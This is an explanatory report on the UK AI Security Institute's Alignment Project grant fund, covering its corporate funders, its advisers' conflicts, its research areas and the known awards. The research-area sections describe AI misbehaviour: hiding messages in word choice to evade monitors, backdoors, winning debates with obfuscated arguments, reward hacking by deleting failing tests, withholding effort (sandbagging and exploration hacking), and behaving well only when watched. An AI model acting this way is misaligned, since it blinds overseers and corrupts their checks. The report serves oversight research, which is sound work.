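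The assurance doesn't explain how OpenAI's 12 projects were chosen. AISI's guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI may have given up this option, or it may have chosen from a list that AISI had approved, in which case it could still reasonably say that it had left the process alone. All four of CIFAR's projects are in Canada, which shows how a partner's remit can affect what it pays for. That preference is harmless and obvious, but it would be much harder to see if an AI company preferred research that was unlikely to embarrass it.

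Anthropic and AWS were partners before applications opened, so the timing does not show whether they helped choose the grants. In the launch announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the project's attention to how AI systems work but did not mention the company's role in choosing grants.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs research funds for donors, helps administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI's announcement did not describe the non-profit's duties any further. An intermediary can partly separate researchers from the company funding them, for example by handling payments so that grantees do not have to report to OpenAI. How much this protects researchers depends on Renaissance Philanthropy's agreement with OpenAI, and it protects them very little if the non-profit only transfers the money.

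### The advisory board

The fund has seven expert advisers to "guide the direction and research focus", according to the AI Security Institute. Most are academics, and they include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The advisers give the fund scientific authority but are less of a guarantee of its independence.

One adviser, Zico Kolter, was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, as Transformer noted. AISI's page identified him only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon University. He was advising on the fund's focus more than six months before OpenAI gave it money. He was only one of seven advisers, and there was a good scientific case for including him because he is a leading specialist in the subject, but AISI should still have mentioned his connection to OpenAI.

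Bengio, who sat on the board, also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI's award announcement gave it as the first of three examples. There is no sign that Bengio or the other advisers chose projects, and AISI had told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The announcement named Bengio as LawZero's founder but didn't mention that he was on the board or explain how AISI had handled the conflict.

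### Publication and the wider relationship

One applicant asked AISI whether grantees would need approval to publish, partly because there were "multiple funders in the background". AISI answered that it would decide on restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and advised grantees to check with the funder before releasing results. A restriction can be justified, for example when researchers discover a new way to make a model help with a cyberattack, but AISI did not rule out a company asking to see unwelcome findings first.

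Grantees keep ownership of what they invent, while the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could let AI companies use the research, which is mostly good, because a method for keeping AI systems honest does little good if the companies that build them can't use it.

AISI may have more to lose than any grantee. It already relies on AI companies' goodwill to test their models, and some of those companies now help fund one of its main research programmes. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that Britain signed a wider agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 on AI security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British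 biosecurity laboratory. £5.6 million is small by comparison, and returning it would do little to make AISI independent.

Relying on philanthropy instead of companies would also have exposed the field to funders' influence, because a field that depends heavily on one foundation has to care about that foundation's preferences. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in this area and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) came from a much wider group of funders, though over a different period.

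The government could have replaced OpenAI's contribution. ARIA, one of the fund's public partners, was already spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a related programme that seeks mathematical assurances about advanced systems. Company funding was a sign of growing support for alignment research, as ministers said, but they did not explain why the research needed money from the companies whose products it studied.

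Outsiders can confirm the size of OpenAI's grant because OpenAI and DSIT gave the same figure. The grant became public after applications had closed. The award announcements identify the funders of only the four Canadian projects, and they do not name the reviewers or the members of the moderation board. AISI could answer most of the doubts about selection by publishing the funder of each project and stating whether any company had scored the proposals.

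## Which research areas did the Alignment Project name, and what does each ask?

The Alignment Project had two goals, AI control and alignment, and applicants could address either. To show them what the work might involve, AISI listed eleven research areas, from cryptography to cognitive science, with more than a hundred example questions.

### Why the areas follow academic disciplines

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists "discipline-specific questions" rather than grouping research by risks such as deception, hidden messages and sabotage. AISI wanted experts from many fields to apply and expected them to go straight to the questions in their own field. An economist may not know whether her work relates to deceptive AI, but she will recognise a question about contracts.

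Six of the eleven areas have established research communities outside AI safety: information theory, complexity theory, economics, probability, learning theory and cognitive science. The other five (reinforcement learning, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training and control) are specialisms within AI research, and most people who would recognise them already work on AI.

The arrangement also scatters each problem across several headings, as the table shows.

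| Problem | Areas with questions about it |
|---|---|
| Supervising AI through debate | Complexity, economics, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, benchmarks, post-training |
| Backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger | Information theory, complexity, learning theory, reinforcement learning, benchmarks |
| Finding the situations in which a model would misbehave | Complexity, probabilistic methods, learning theory, interpretability |
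| Models that deliberately underperform | Complexity, reinforcement learning, interpretability, benchmarks, post-training |
| Training a model to be consistent, without human ratings | Learning theory, reinforcement learning, post-training |

Two passages, one on consistency and one on reward models, appear word for word under both reinforcement learning and post-training, so the number of projects in each area is a poor guide to how much money went to a particular problem.

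The list runs roughly from the most theoretical area to the most empirical, and some areas have far more detail than others. UK AISI warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail as a sign of importance. It had written most about the subjects its own teams and collaborators worked on, which is why so many of the questions concern debate. UK AISI also claimed in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates", although researchers had already published work on some of them.

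Applicants did not have to choose a question from the list. UK AISI particularly welcomed proposals in the priority areas but required only that proposals serve the fund's objectives. It also pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

### Information theory and cryptography

Developers can supervise an AI model partly by reading what it writes, including the notes it makes while working out an answer. This fails if the model can hide messages in ordinary text, which is called steganography. For example, if a page has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, such as "big" and "large", the model could send any one of about a million messages through its choice of words, and a reader would not notice.

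Two questions in UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* are whether there are theoretical limits to how much information a model can hide in natural language, and how well defences such as paraphrasing work. In this example, a second program that rewrote the page with its own synonyms would destroy the message, but it might miss one hidden in the order of the arguments. If mathematicians could prove that only a few bits survive paraphrasing, a developer would know that a model could pass on a brief signal but not a detailed plan.

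The other half of the area concerns backdoors. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of the fund's advisers, and her colleagues showed how to insert an undetectable backdoor, but their method requires a network with a special mathematical structure. UK AISI asks whether a more general method exists. If one does, inspecting a finished model could not rule out a backdoor, and developers would have to rely on controlling how they trained it.

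### Complexity theory and the debate game

Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. It applies to alignment because a person supervising a very capable AI is like a slow computer checking the work of a fast one. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* covers several ways to check such work, but its longest list of questions is about debate.

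*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the basic proposal. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge has to settle only the points on which they disagree.

Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to estimate how much this might help. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle only problems in NP, a class in which a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku grid. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but that may take an enormous amount of time.

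They also ran a simple experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. This shows that the game can work, but a person judging an argument about medicine or law has a much harder task than a program choosing among ten digits.

### A million steps and one check

In the simplest version of the game, two AI systems, a claimant and a challenger, disagree about the result of a computation with 1,048,576 steps. The judge has time to check only one step.

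The claimant first states what was in the computer's memory at the halfway point, after step 524,288. The challenger, which has run the same computation, compares this statement with its own record. If the stated midpoint is wrong, the first half must contain a mistake, because it starts from the correct input and ends in a false state. If the midpoint is right but the final result is wrong, the mistake must be in the second half. The challenger names the half with the mistake, and the claimant states what was in memory at the middle of that half.

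Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 1,024 steps are left after ten rounds and one after 20. The judge then checks whether that one step follows from the state before it. A competent challenger always defeats a false claim, because the disputed stretch always begins in a true state and ends in a false one. If the claim is true, the challenger can only lead the judge to a correct step, so the claim always wins. Doubling the length of the computation would add one round.

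*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this halving method as the first of several protocols. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time. In the 2018 proposal, an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps to win. In the new protocols, it needs only somewhat more work than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

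The halving method still requires the judge to follow what was in memory at each midpoint, which is slow when the computation uses a large memory. A second protocol avoids this through cross-examination. The claimant writes out the whole computation, the challenger points to a supposed mistake, and the judge reads only that part. Copies of each debater may also have to answer questions. The copies cannot talk to one another, so a lying debater has to give answers that match its copies' answers without knowing what they said.

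### What happens when a step needs a human opinion

Most questions that matter for alignment cannot be settled by arithmetic alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI has to decide whether a particular study has a clear flaw, for which there is no formula. They treat such a decision as a question to an "oracle", which stands for human judgement and gives answers without explaining them.

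This is also why they use two debaters. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak judge can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their main results no longer hold when the computation can consult such a box (an oracle). Having two provers compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-prover methods to computations that use an oracle, so debate may not be the only solution.

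People also disagree with one another. In the caffeine example, the claimant leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. The challenger objects, so the judge puts the question to human raters. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, the claimant wins.

The theorem for this case uses a number, K, to measure how much the final answer depends on small shifts in people's judgements. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in every judgement changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument.

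That number can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as published requires the judge to measure opinion to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes roughly 20 million samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably chose these figures to simplify the proof, and a practical version would need far fewer samples. But the theorem guarantees only that the number of samples does not grow with the length of the argument, and a developer would also need that number to be small enough to collect.

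The results depend on three other assumptions. A complete argument, of any length, must exist that people could check given enough time. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately. The human judgements must also be right on the whole, because the theorem allows for random disagreement but not for mistakes that most people share.

The first assumption requires a lot of work even when it holds. For a large piece of software, the AI would have to document how and why every part of the code works, including parts that nobody disputes.

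### When neither side can find the flaw

It would take less work to let the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and expand only the disputed ones. This works in the million-step example because the challenger can run the computation and see where the claimant went wrong, but it fails when the smaller claims are harder to check than the original question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a claimant says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

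The claimant divides the numbers up to the square root, where one of the two factors must lie, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. It picks a range more or less at random, and the claimant divides that range into ten more. They continue until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge checks that number, finds that the claimant was right about it, and rewards the claimant even though its original claim was false.

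Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater can win with little effort because it doesn't need to know where its own mistake is, while an honest opponent would find it nearly impossible to locate that mistake. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

The judge can't solve the problem by accepting the challenger's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could then defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

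### How prover-estimator debate works

The 2025 protocol changes which side has to find the mistake. Its two players are a prover, who defends a claim, and an estimator, who says how likely things are to be true. They play as follows:

1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
3. The prover chooses a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
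4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of that error. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a range without one. The claim about that range is true, so the estimator was wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to about one point, and the prover earns almost nothing from the lie.

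The disadvantage is that an honest prover has a harder job, because the estimator can give low probabilities to many true claims at once. The prover needs an argument whose conclusion remains likely even when there is some doubt about each of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

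Their example is a claim that most published studies of a drug find it effective. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study can produce at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, and that has the answers to all the smaller claims, can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can stop it from gaining on average, even if the argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each round has few smaller claims.

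Stability therefore affects how useful the method is but not how safe it is. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Rejecting it is the better error if a false answer is more dangerous than no answer, but the developer would lose the AI's help on those questions. The developer could at least tell that this was happening, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known level.

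### The cost of the theorem, and a correction

Prover-estimator debate works poorly for the million-step computation. The result is right only if both halves are right, so a 1% doubt about each half can become a 2% doubt about the whole. Over 20 rounds, this doubling can multiply the doubt by about a million. By the theorem's formula, an honest prover can then count on an average reward of only about one two-millionth of a point, which would be very hard to detect in training. The 2023 protocols suit this kind of problem better, while prover-estimator debate suits arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence.

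Even then, the prover has to present the evidence in small groups, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is already about a billion, so a prover could not present all 60 drug studies at once.

One of UK AISI's questions is whether complexity theorists can remove any of these factors or prove that they are unavoidable. A more efficient estimator might make the method practical for real AI systems, while a proof that the factors are unavoidable would save others from trying to remove them.

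The agenda also asks whether the theorem uses the right definition of stability. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem caused by that definition. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the new definition. Geoffrey Irving did his share of the work at AISI, so the institute was asking outsiders to test and improve a method it had helped invent.

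Several other questions concern the gap between the theorem and ordinary arguments. UK AISI asks how to tell when evidence is independent. Ten studies of a drug may look independent but all use the same patients' records, so one mistake could undermine all of them. UK AISI also points out that most arguments have at least one unstable point. For example, if the AI misunderstands the question at the start, no amount of later evidence will help.

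Another possible improvement is to aim for honesty instead of correctness. The current theorem guarantees nothing about questions that debate cannot settle, so the AI could give any answer to them. If researchers could define honesty precisely and prove a weaker result about it, people might still get the AI's best guess on these questions, with good reason to believe it was not lying.

### Economic theory and game theory

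Economists have long studied how to get useful work from someone who knows more than you do and wants something different. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* applies this to AI systems, which may be able to do things their developers never thought of.

One question starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that if an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. A farm example shows why this is safe. The owner pays her manager 40% of the harvest's value. She knows of one method that produces £100,000 and costs the manager £20,000, which leaves him £20,000.

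He may know other methods, but he will use one only if it leaves him at least as well off. Whichever method he uses, his 40% must be worth at least £20,000. The harvest must then be worth at least £50,000, which leaves the owner at least £30,000.

But suppose a banned pesticide would raise the harvest to £130,000 at no extra cost to the manager, and would also poison the land and cost the owner £1 million. The manager's profit would rise from £20,000 to £32,000, so the contract gives him a reason to use the pesticide. Carroll assumes that no such action exists. UK AISI does not want to assume this about AI, and asks for the best arrangement when lowering the risk of serious harm also makes the system less useful.

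If an AI agent does a company's purchasing, for example, the company could require a person to approve every payment above £1,000. A lower limit makes sabotage harder but slows the work. A solution to the problem could help the company set the limit without listing everything the agent might do.

The comparison with a manager is imperfect because an AI developer can change the system's preferences by training it further. The system may therefore behave well only to avoid being changed. Standard economic models usually treat preferences as fixed, so economists would have to adapt their theory to apply it here.

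### Probabilistic methods

Some failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion requests, a test of a million requests has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. A popular chatbot could still receive a billion requests within days or weeks. A model might also evade detection by misbehaving only in the rare cases where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice.

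UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* mainly asks how to estimate the chance of a dangerous answer that is too rare for random sampling to reveal. One approach would be to study the model's internal calculations and work out how close it comes to giving such an answer on ordinary requests. If this were reliable, a developer could estimate the probability of a rare danger before releasing the model.

This area also covers Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI", which would track its uncertainty about different explanations of the world and have a deliberately limited role. A user could then ask what the system believes, rather than what a person would probably say. One open question is how to check whether such a system has learned the right probabilities, since nobody knows the correct ones.

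### Learning theory

Learning theorists study what a program will do in situations not in its training data. Many different rules can fit the same data. If someone always checks the answers during training, a model that is always honest will give the same answers as a model that is honest only when someone is checking. Which of the two a developer gets depends on details of the training process that nobody fully understands.

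UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists dozens of questions, including how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it on something else. One of the more practical questions is about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer. These predictions are approximate, and a capable AI may learn to exploit their errors.

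UK AISI suggests training two reward models that use different information. For an AI that repairs software, one reward model might receive only whether the program passes its tests, while the other receives only the changes to the code. At first, both reward genuine repairs, so they push the AI in the same direction. Then the AI discovers that it can delete a test that the program fails. The first reward model rewards this, but the second may not.

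Researchers could test whether a sudden disagreement between the two reward models predicts reward hacking before it becomes established. They would use tasks where they can measure the real quality of the work separately, and record when the models began to disagree and whether reward hacking followed. If the warning proved reliable, a developer could stop the training and correct the reward.

Disagreement between reward models might not be a reliable warning sign. The models may disagree just because one has better information, which would cause false alarms. Or they may share a blind spot because they learned from the same human ratings, in which case there would be no alarm.

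Learning theory is also relevant to the guarantees in debate, which hold only on average. If a method makes an AI honest in 99.9% of cases, an AI that answers a million questions a day will give 1,000 dishonest answers a day, possibly including the ones that matter most. UK AISI asks how developers could keep the error rate low after release, when users ask about things that were not in the training data, and how to limit the damage from the remaining errors.

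### Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results. A model could resist this training by never trying a certain action, because its developer then cannot reward that action and make it more common. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model does it deliberately.

In a debate, a model might notice a flaw in its opponent's argument and choose not to mention it, which is a form of exploration hacking. The judge would then accept a false answer even though the rules of the debate were sound. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests freezing one debater and training the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. It is not conclusive, because a model that wanted to withhold an argument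 could keep doing so during the extra training. A better test would give developers more confidence that a model's performance reflects its real abilities.

UK AISI also wanted researchers to test the newer debate protocols on existing language models. When it wrote its agenda, most experiments had used something close to the 2018 version, and researchers had struggled to show any benefit from debates with more than two exchanges.

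### Cognitive science

Almost all the methods above eventually depend on a person's judgement, and people make mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors don't, because most people make them in the same direction. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to design the rating process so that fewer systematic errors reach the model.

Suppose raters are choosing between two answers to a medical question, one cautious and correct, the other confident and wrong. Each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer because it sounds more expert. A developer who asks one rater will get the wrong answer 60% of the time, but a developer who asks 101 raters and takes the majority view will get it about 98% of the time. Pooling opinions makes the result worse here, though it would help by the same amount if each rater had a 60% chance of being right.

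Training then spreads the mistake. A reward model trained on these ratings scores confident answers higher, so the AI learns to sound confident. It may also do this in law and engineering, where no rater made the original mistake.

UK AISI asks whether it would help to give more weight to raters who are more confident in their own judgement. In the medical example, this works if the people who chose the wrong answer had doubts about it. It would make things worse if the answer's confident tone also made them more sure of themselves.

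An experiment could settle this for a particular kind of question. Researchers would give people questions with known answers, ask how sure they were, and train one model on ratings weighted by confidence and another on the unweighted ratings. They could then compare how often each model was right. Developers would learn whether confidence is worth collecting, although the result might differ for questions whose answers nobody knows, and those matter most for very capable AI.

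Cognitive scientists could also test debate with people in place of AI systems. Earlier studies at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination should make ambiguity harder to exploit, but it is difficult to reproduce with people. A developer can copy an AI debater as it was ten minutes ago and ask the copy what it meant, whereas a human debater remembers everything that has happened since.

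### Interpretability, benchmarks, post-training and control

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. One hope is to build a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether researchers can distinguish an intention to deceive from falsehood. A model that repeats an outdated drug dose may not be lying, and a model can deceive a patient using only carefully chosen true facts. A detector that could make this distinction would let developers check whether a model was honest even on subjects they did not understand.

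Benchmark design means turning a general worry into a test that researchers can repeat and use to compare results. For example, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks for a collection of questions on which a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. A proof shows that prover-estimator debate can resist such arguments under certain conditions. With a shared collection, researchers could test whether it does so with real models and everyday questions, and compare it fairly with other methods.

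Post-training is the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. It usually relies on human ratings, which are expensive and become less reliable as tasks get harder. Consistency training avoids them by rewarding a model when its answers don't contradict each other. For example, if one answer is that bridge A is longer than bridge B, another should not be that B is longer than A. According to UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a 2025 experiment with this method produced results almost as good as training with human labels.

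Researchers do not yet know whether consistency training can correct a model that is already misaligned. A deceptive model can also give consistent answers, so the training might only make its lies more coherent. If researchers could show when consistency leads to true answers, developers could train models on tasks that people cannot judge, such as giving advice about an experiment that will take years.

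The last area, AI control, concerns practical ways to prevent catastrophes while alignment methods remain unreliable.

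## Were the alignment areas new, and who received the money?

AISI believed that the AI safety community underrated the subjects on its list, and it hoped the list would be a novel contribution. People can underrate a subject for years, so AISI could be right about that even if none of the eleven areas was new. Its hope that the list would be novel is harder to reconcile with its admission that it had written most about work its own staff already did.

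### What an earlier funder had asked for

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots. It eventually recommended $15.7 million for 23 researchers, an average of about $680,000 each, and grouped them under four headings plus "other". The table compares those headings with AISI's areas and lists earlier research on the same questions.

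| AISI's area, 2025 | Open Philanthropy's heading, 2021 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | None | Undetectable backdoors (2022) |
| Complexity theory | None | Debate (from 2018) |
| Economic theory and game theory | None | Mostly general economics, such as Carroll's result on contracts (2015) |
| Probabilistic methods | None | Bengio's Scientist AI (early 2025) |
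| Learning theory | None | Studies of how models change during training |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Debate experiments; studies of models that underperform on purpose |
| Cognitive science | Partly: enhancing human feedback | OpenAI's debate experiments with people |
| Interpretability | Same name | Five of the 23 grants |
| Benchmark design | Partly: measuring and forecasting risks | Two of the 23 grants |
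| Post-training | Partly: enhancing human feedback; truthful and honest AI | Fifteen of the 23 grants |
| AI control | None | AISI's own outline of a safety argument (2025) |

Only interpretability appears under the same name in both lists. None of the five most theoretical areas had a heading in the 2021 list, and 15 of the 23 grants went to work on human feedback or honesty. This is some evidence for AISI's claim that safety funders had neglected theory. But Open Philanthropy had asked for projects that worked with deep learning systems, so purely theoretical work in complexity theory would hardly have qualified. One funder's list also can't show what the whole research community thought worth doing.

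The last column counts against any stronger claim of novelty. The theory of debate, for example, already had a continuous history, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) traces from the 2018 proposal through the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator versions. The paper then raises a problem that those versions do not address. A debater can be honest and obey every rule, yet reveal information that its developer wanted to keep private. For instance, it might win an argument about a treatment by accurately quoting a patient's medical records.

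AISI staff had helped write much of this earlier work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), lists two safety cases that AISI published in 2025. One, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, is an argument for alignment based on debate, and the other is about control. According to the paper, none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases had been through formal peer review. Few independent experts had therefore checked the arguments, which gave AISI a good reason to bring in outsiders even where the subject was not new.

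The most original feature of the list was its audience, since Open Philanthropy's headings make sense mainly to someone who already works on AI.

### How AISI looked for outsiders

Nine days after applications opened, AISI's chief scientist invited users of Lean to a three-day meeting in London (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, and most of the people he invited had never thought about alignment. Irving wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who "have not worked in the space before".

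Irving suggested they could use their skills to verify ordinary software, such as the programs that stop an intruder from stealing or altering an AI model, and to turn the mathematics of AI safety into proofs that a computer can check. A computer check would probably have exposed an error in the first version of AISI's prover-estimator theorem, since nobody can complete a valid proof of a false statement. It would not have shown whether the theorem's assumptions apply to real AI systems.

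The only person who replied on the forum asked, "Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with links to the agenda. He had asked people to respond by email, so the single reply is little evidence of how many were interested. But the question suggests that the connection was not obvious even to people comfortable with formal proofs.

The conference ran from 29 to 31 October 2025, after the deadline for full proposals, so it came too late to bring anyone into the first round. People who first heard about alignment there would have had to wait for the second round, which did not open. Irving's post was early enough to help, since readers had about a month to apply.

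AISI also chose advisers whom researchers in other disciplines might recognise. It lists the complexity theorist Andrea Lincoln, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The advisers also include people from the alignment field, such as Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

### The awards that can be identified

AISI and the recipients' institutions have described eight of the 60 projects in announcements: three that AISI chose as examples, four in Canada and one in Germany. Four papers also include acknowledgements of the fund's support: *How to Avoid Debate*, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). Two of these papers are about similar mathematics and may come from the same grant. Together, the announcements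 and papers cover about a fifth of the portfolio.

| Project or paper | Nearest area | What came before the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Probabilistic methods | The same proposal, under the same name |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economic theory | Decades of economics, mostly about people and firms |
| Predictable optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Learning theory | A training method from 2022 |
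| Models' awareness of tests (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | Benchmark design | A 2025 paper by Abdelnabi on the same problem |
| Trustworthy and secure AI (Kong; Jiang) | Unclear | Both held Canadian research chairs in AI |
| *How to Avoid Debate* | Complexity theory | Debate protocols and the theory of interactive proofs |
| *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* | Complexity theory | The theory of interactive proofs |
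| Reward hacking paper | Interpretability | Existing ways to alter a model's internal activity |
| Midtraining paper | Post-training | Experiments by AI companies |

These projects are not a representative sample of the 60. AISI picked three of them to show the portfolio's range, so they are probably more varied than the rest. The papers appeared within eight months of the announcement, and teams that already had their tools and research question are the most likely to publish that quickly.

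Five of the eight announced projects are led from Canada (including LawZero's in Montreal), two from the United States and one from Germany. None is led from Britain, although this may only reflect which institutions published an announcement.

The two named Canadian researchers are Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. Both belong to the Alberta institute Amii, which says their projects aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure (Amii, 2026). That description would fit almost any of AISI's eleven areas.

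### Scientist AI: an agenda older than the fund

LawZero's Scientist AI is the clearest case of AISI paying for an existing plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a February 2025 paper, published five months before the fund opened, on whether "Scientist AI" could offer a safer path than AI agents. AISI then listed the proposal under probabilistic methods in its agenda, and LawZero won a grant to develop it.

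UK AISI describes two parts to the funded work. The first is a system that records where a statement on the web came from and how far to trust it. If a manufacturer's website says its heater is safe, an ordinary language model learns to write that the heater is safe. Scientist AI would instead learn that the manufacturer claims it is safe, which leaves open whether the claim is true. LawZero hopes this will also keep the system from copying bad behaviour in human writing, since it would treat a threat or a lie as something a person wrote and not as an example to follow.

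In the second part, one component proposes explanations and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone.

Both parts depend on problems that other grantees might have to solve. Ordinary language is transparent only if the components do not hide messages in it, and AISI's call lists hidden messages as an open question. LawZero also needs a way to tell whether a checker has little agency or has only learned to look that way during training.

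LawZero does not appear to have published results from the grant yet. AISI supported a plan it already liked, and the award did not create the idea or give it a new name. That can still be a good use of the money, since a non-profit with a large engineering project may need a grant more than a professor does. AISI also did not hide that the proposal came first.

### A physicist's training method

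The Stanford project also puts something that already existed to a new use. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli want to make the results of AI training easier to predict.

To train a model, a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. People often compare this to a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents error. Friction slows the ball until it stops in one of many valleys, and it is hard to predict which one. Two models with equally few errors in training may therefore behave differently later.

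Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball keeps its energy and cannot come to rest in a high valley. The equations also make it move more slowly where errors are low, so it spends most of its time there. Since energy stays constant, physicists can work out how likely the ball is to be in each part of the landscape, at least if it moves around freely enough.

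The method dates from a 2022 conference paper by Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca, which *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026) cites. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 physics paper that uses such optimisers in data analysis. The method therefore had uses unrelated to alignment, and researchers have continued to develop them.

A second part of the project concerns attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words are relevant to the next one. Many different settings of its internal numbers produce exactly the same output. In physics, a symmetry like this usually comes with a quantity that cannot change, such as the spin of a planet, and that fixed quantity could keep the frictionless ball from reaching some of the landscape. The researchers plan to test whether removing the symmetry makes training faster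 and better. They had already begun this work. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* appeared in January 2026, before AISI announced the award, and credits American foundations and the University of California.

The connection to alignment is new. Silverstein and Ganguli will examine whether they can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions" and away from simpler, misaligned ones. For example, a model might learn the simple rule of telling users what they want to hear, when its developer wanted the more complex rule of telling them the truth.

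Predictability may or may not help with this. The equations describe how likely training is to end at a given set of numbers, but not whether that set produces an honest model. If the flattering model and the truthful one make equally few errors in training, researchers would need to find some other difference between them to make the optimiser favour the truthful one. If they find one, a predictable optimiser could be very useful, because they could calculate how a change in training would affect the chance of getting the truthful model.

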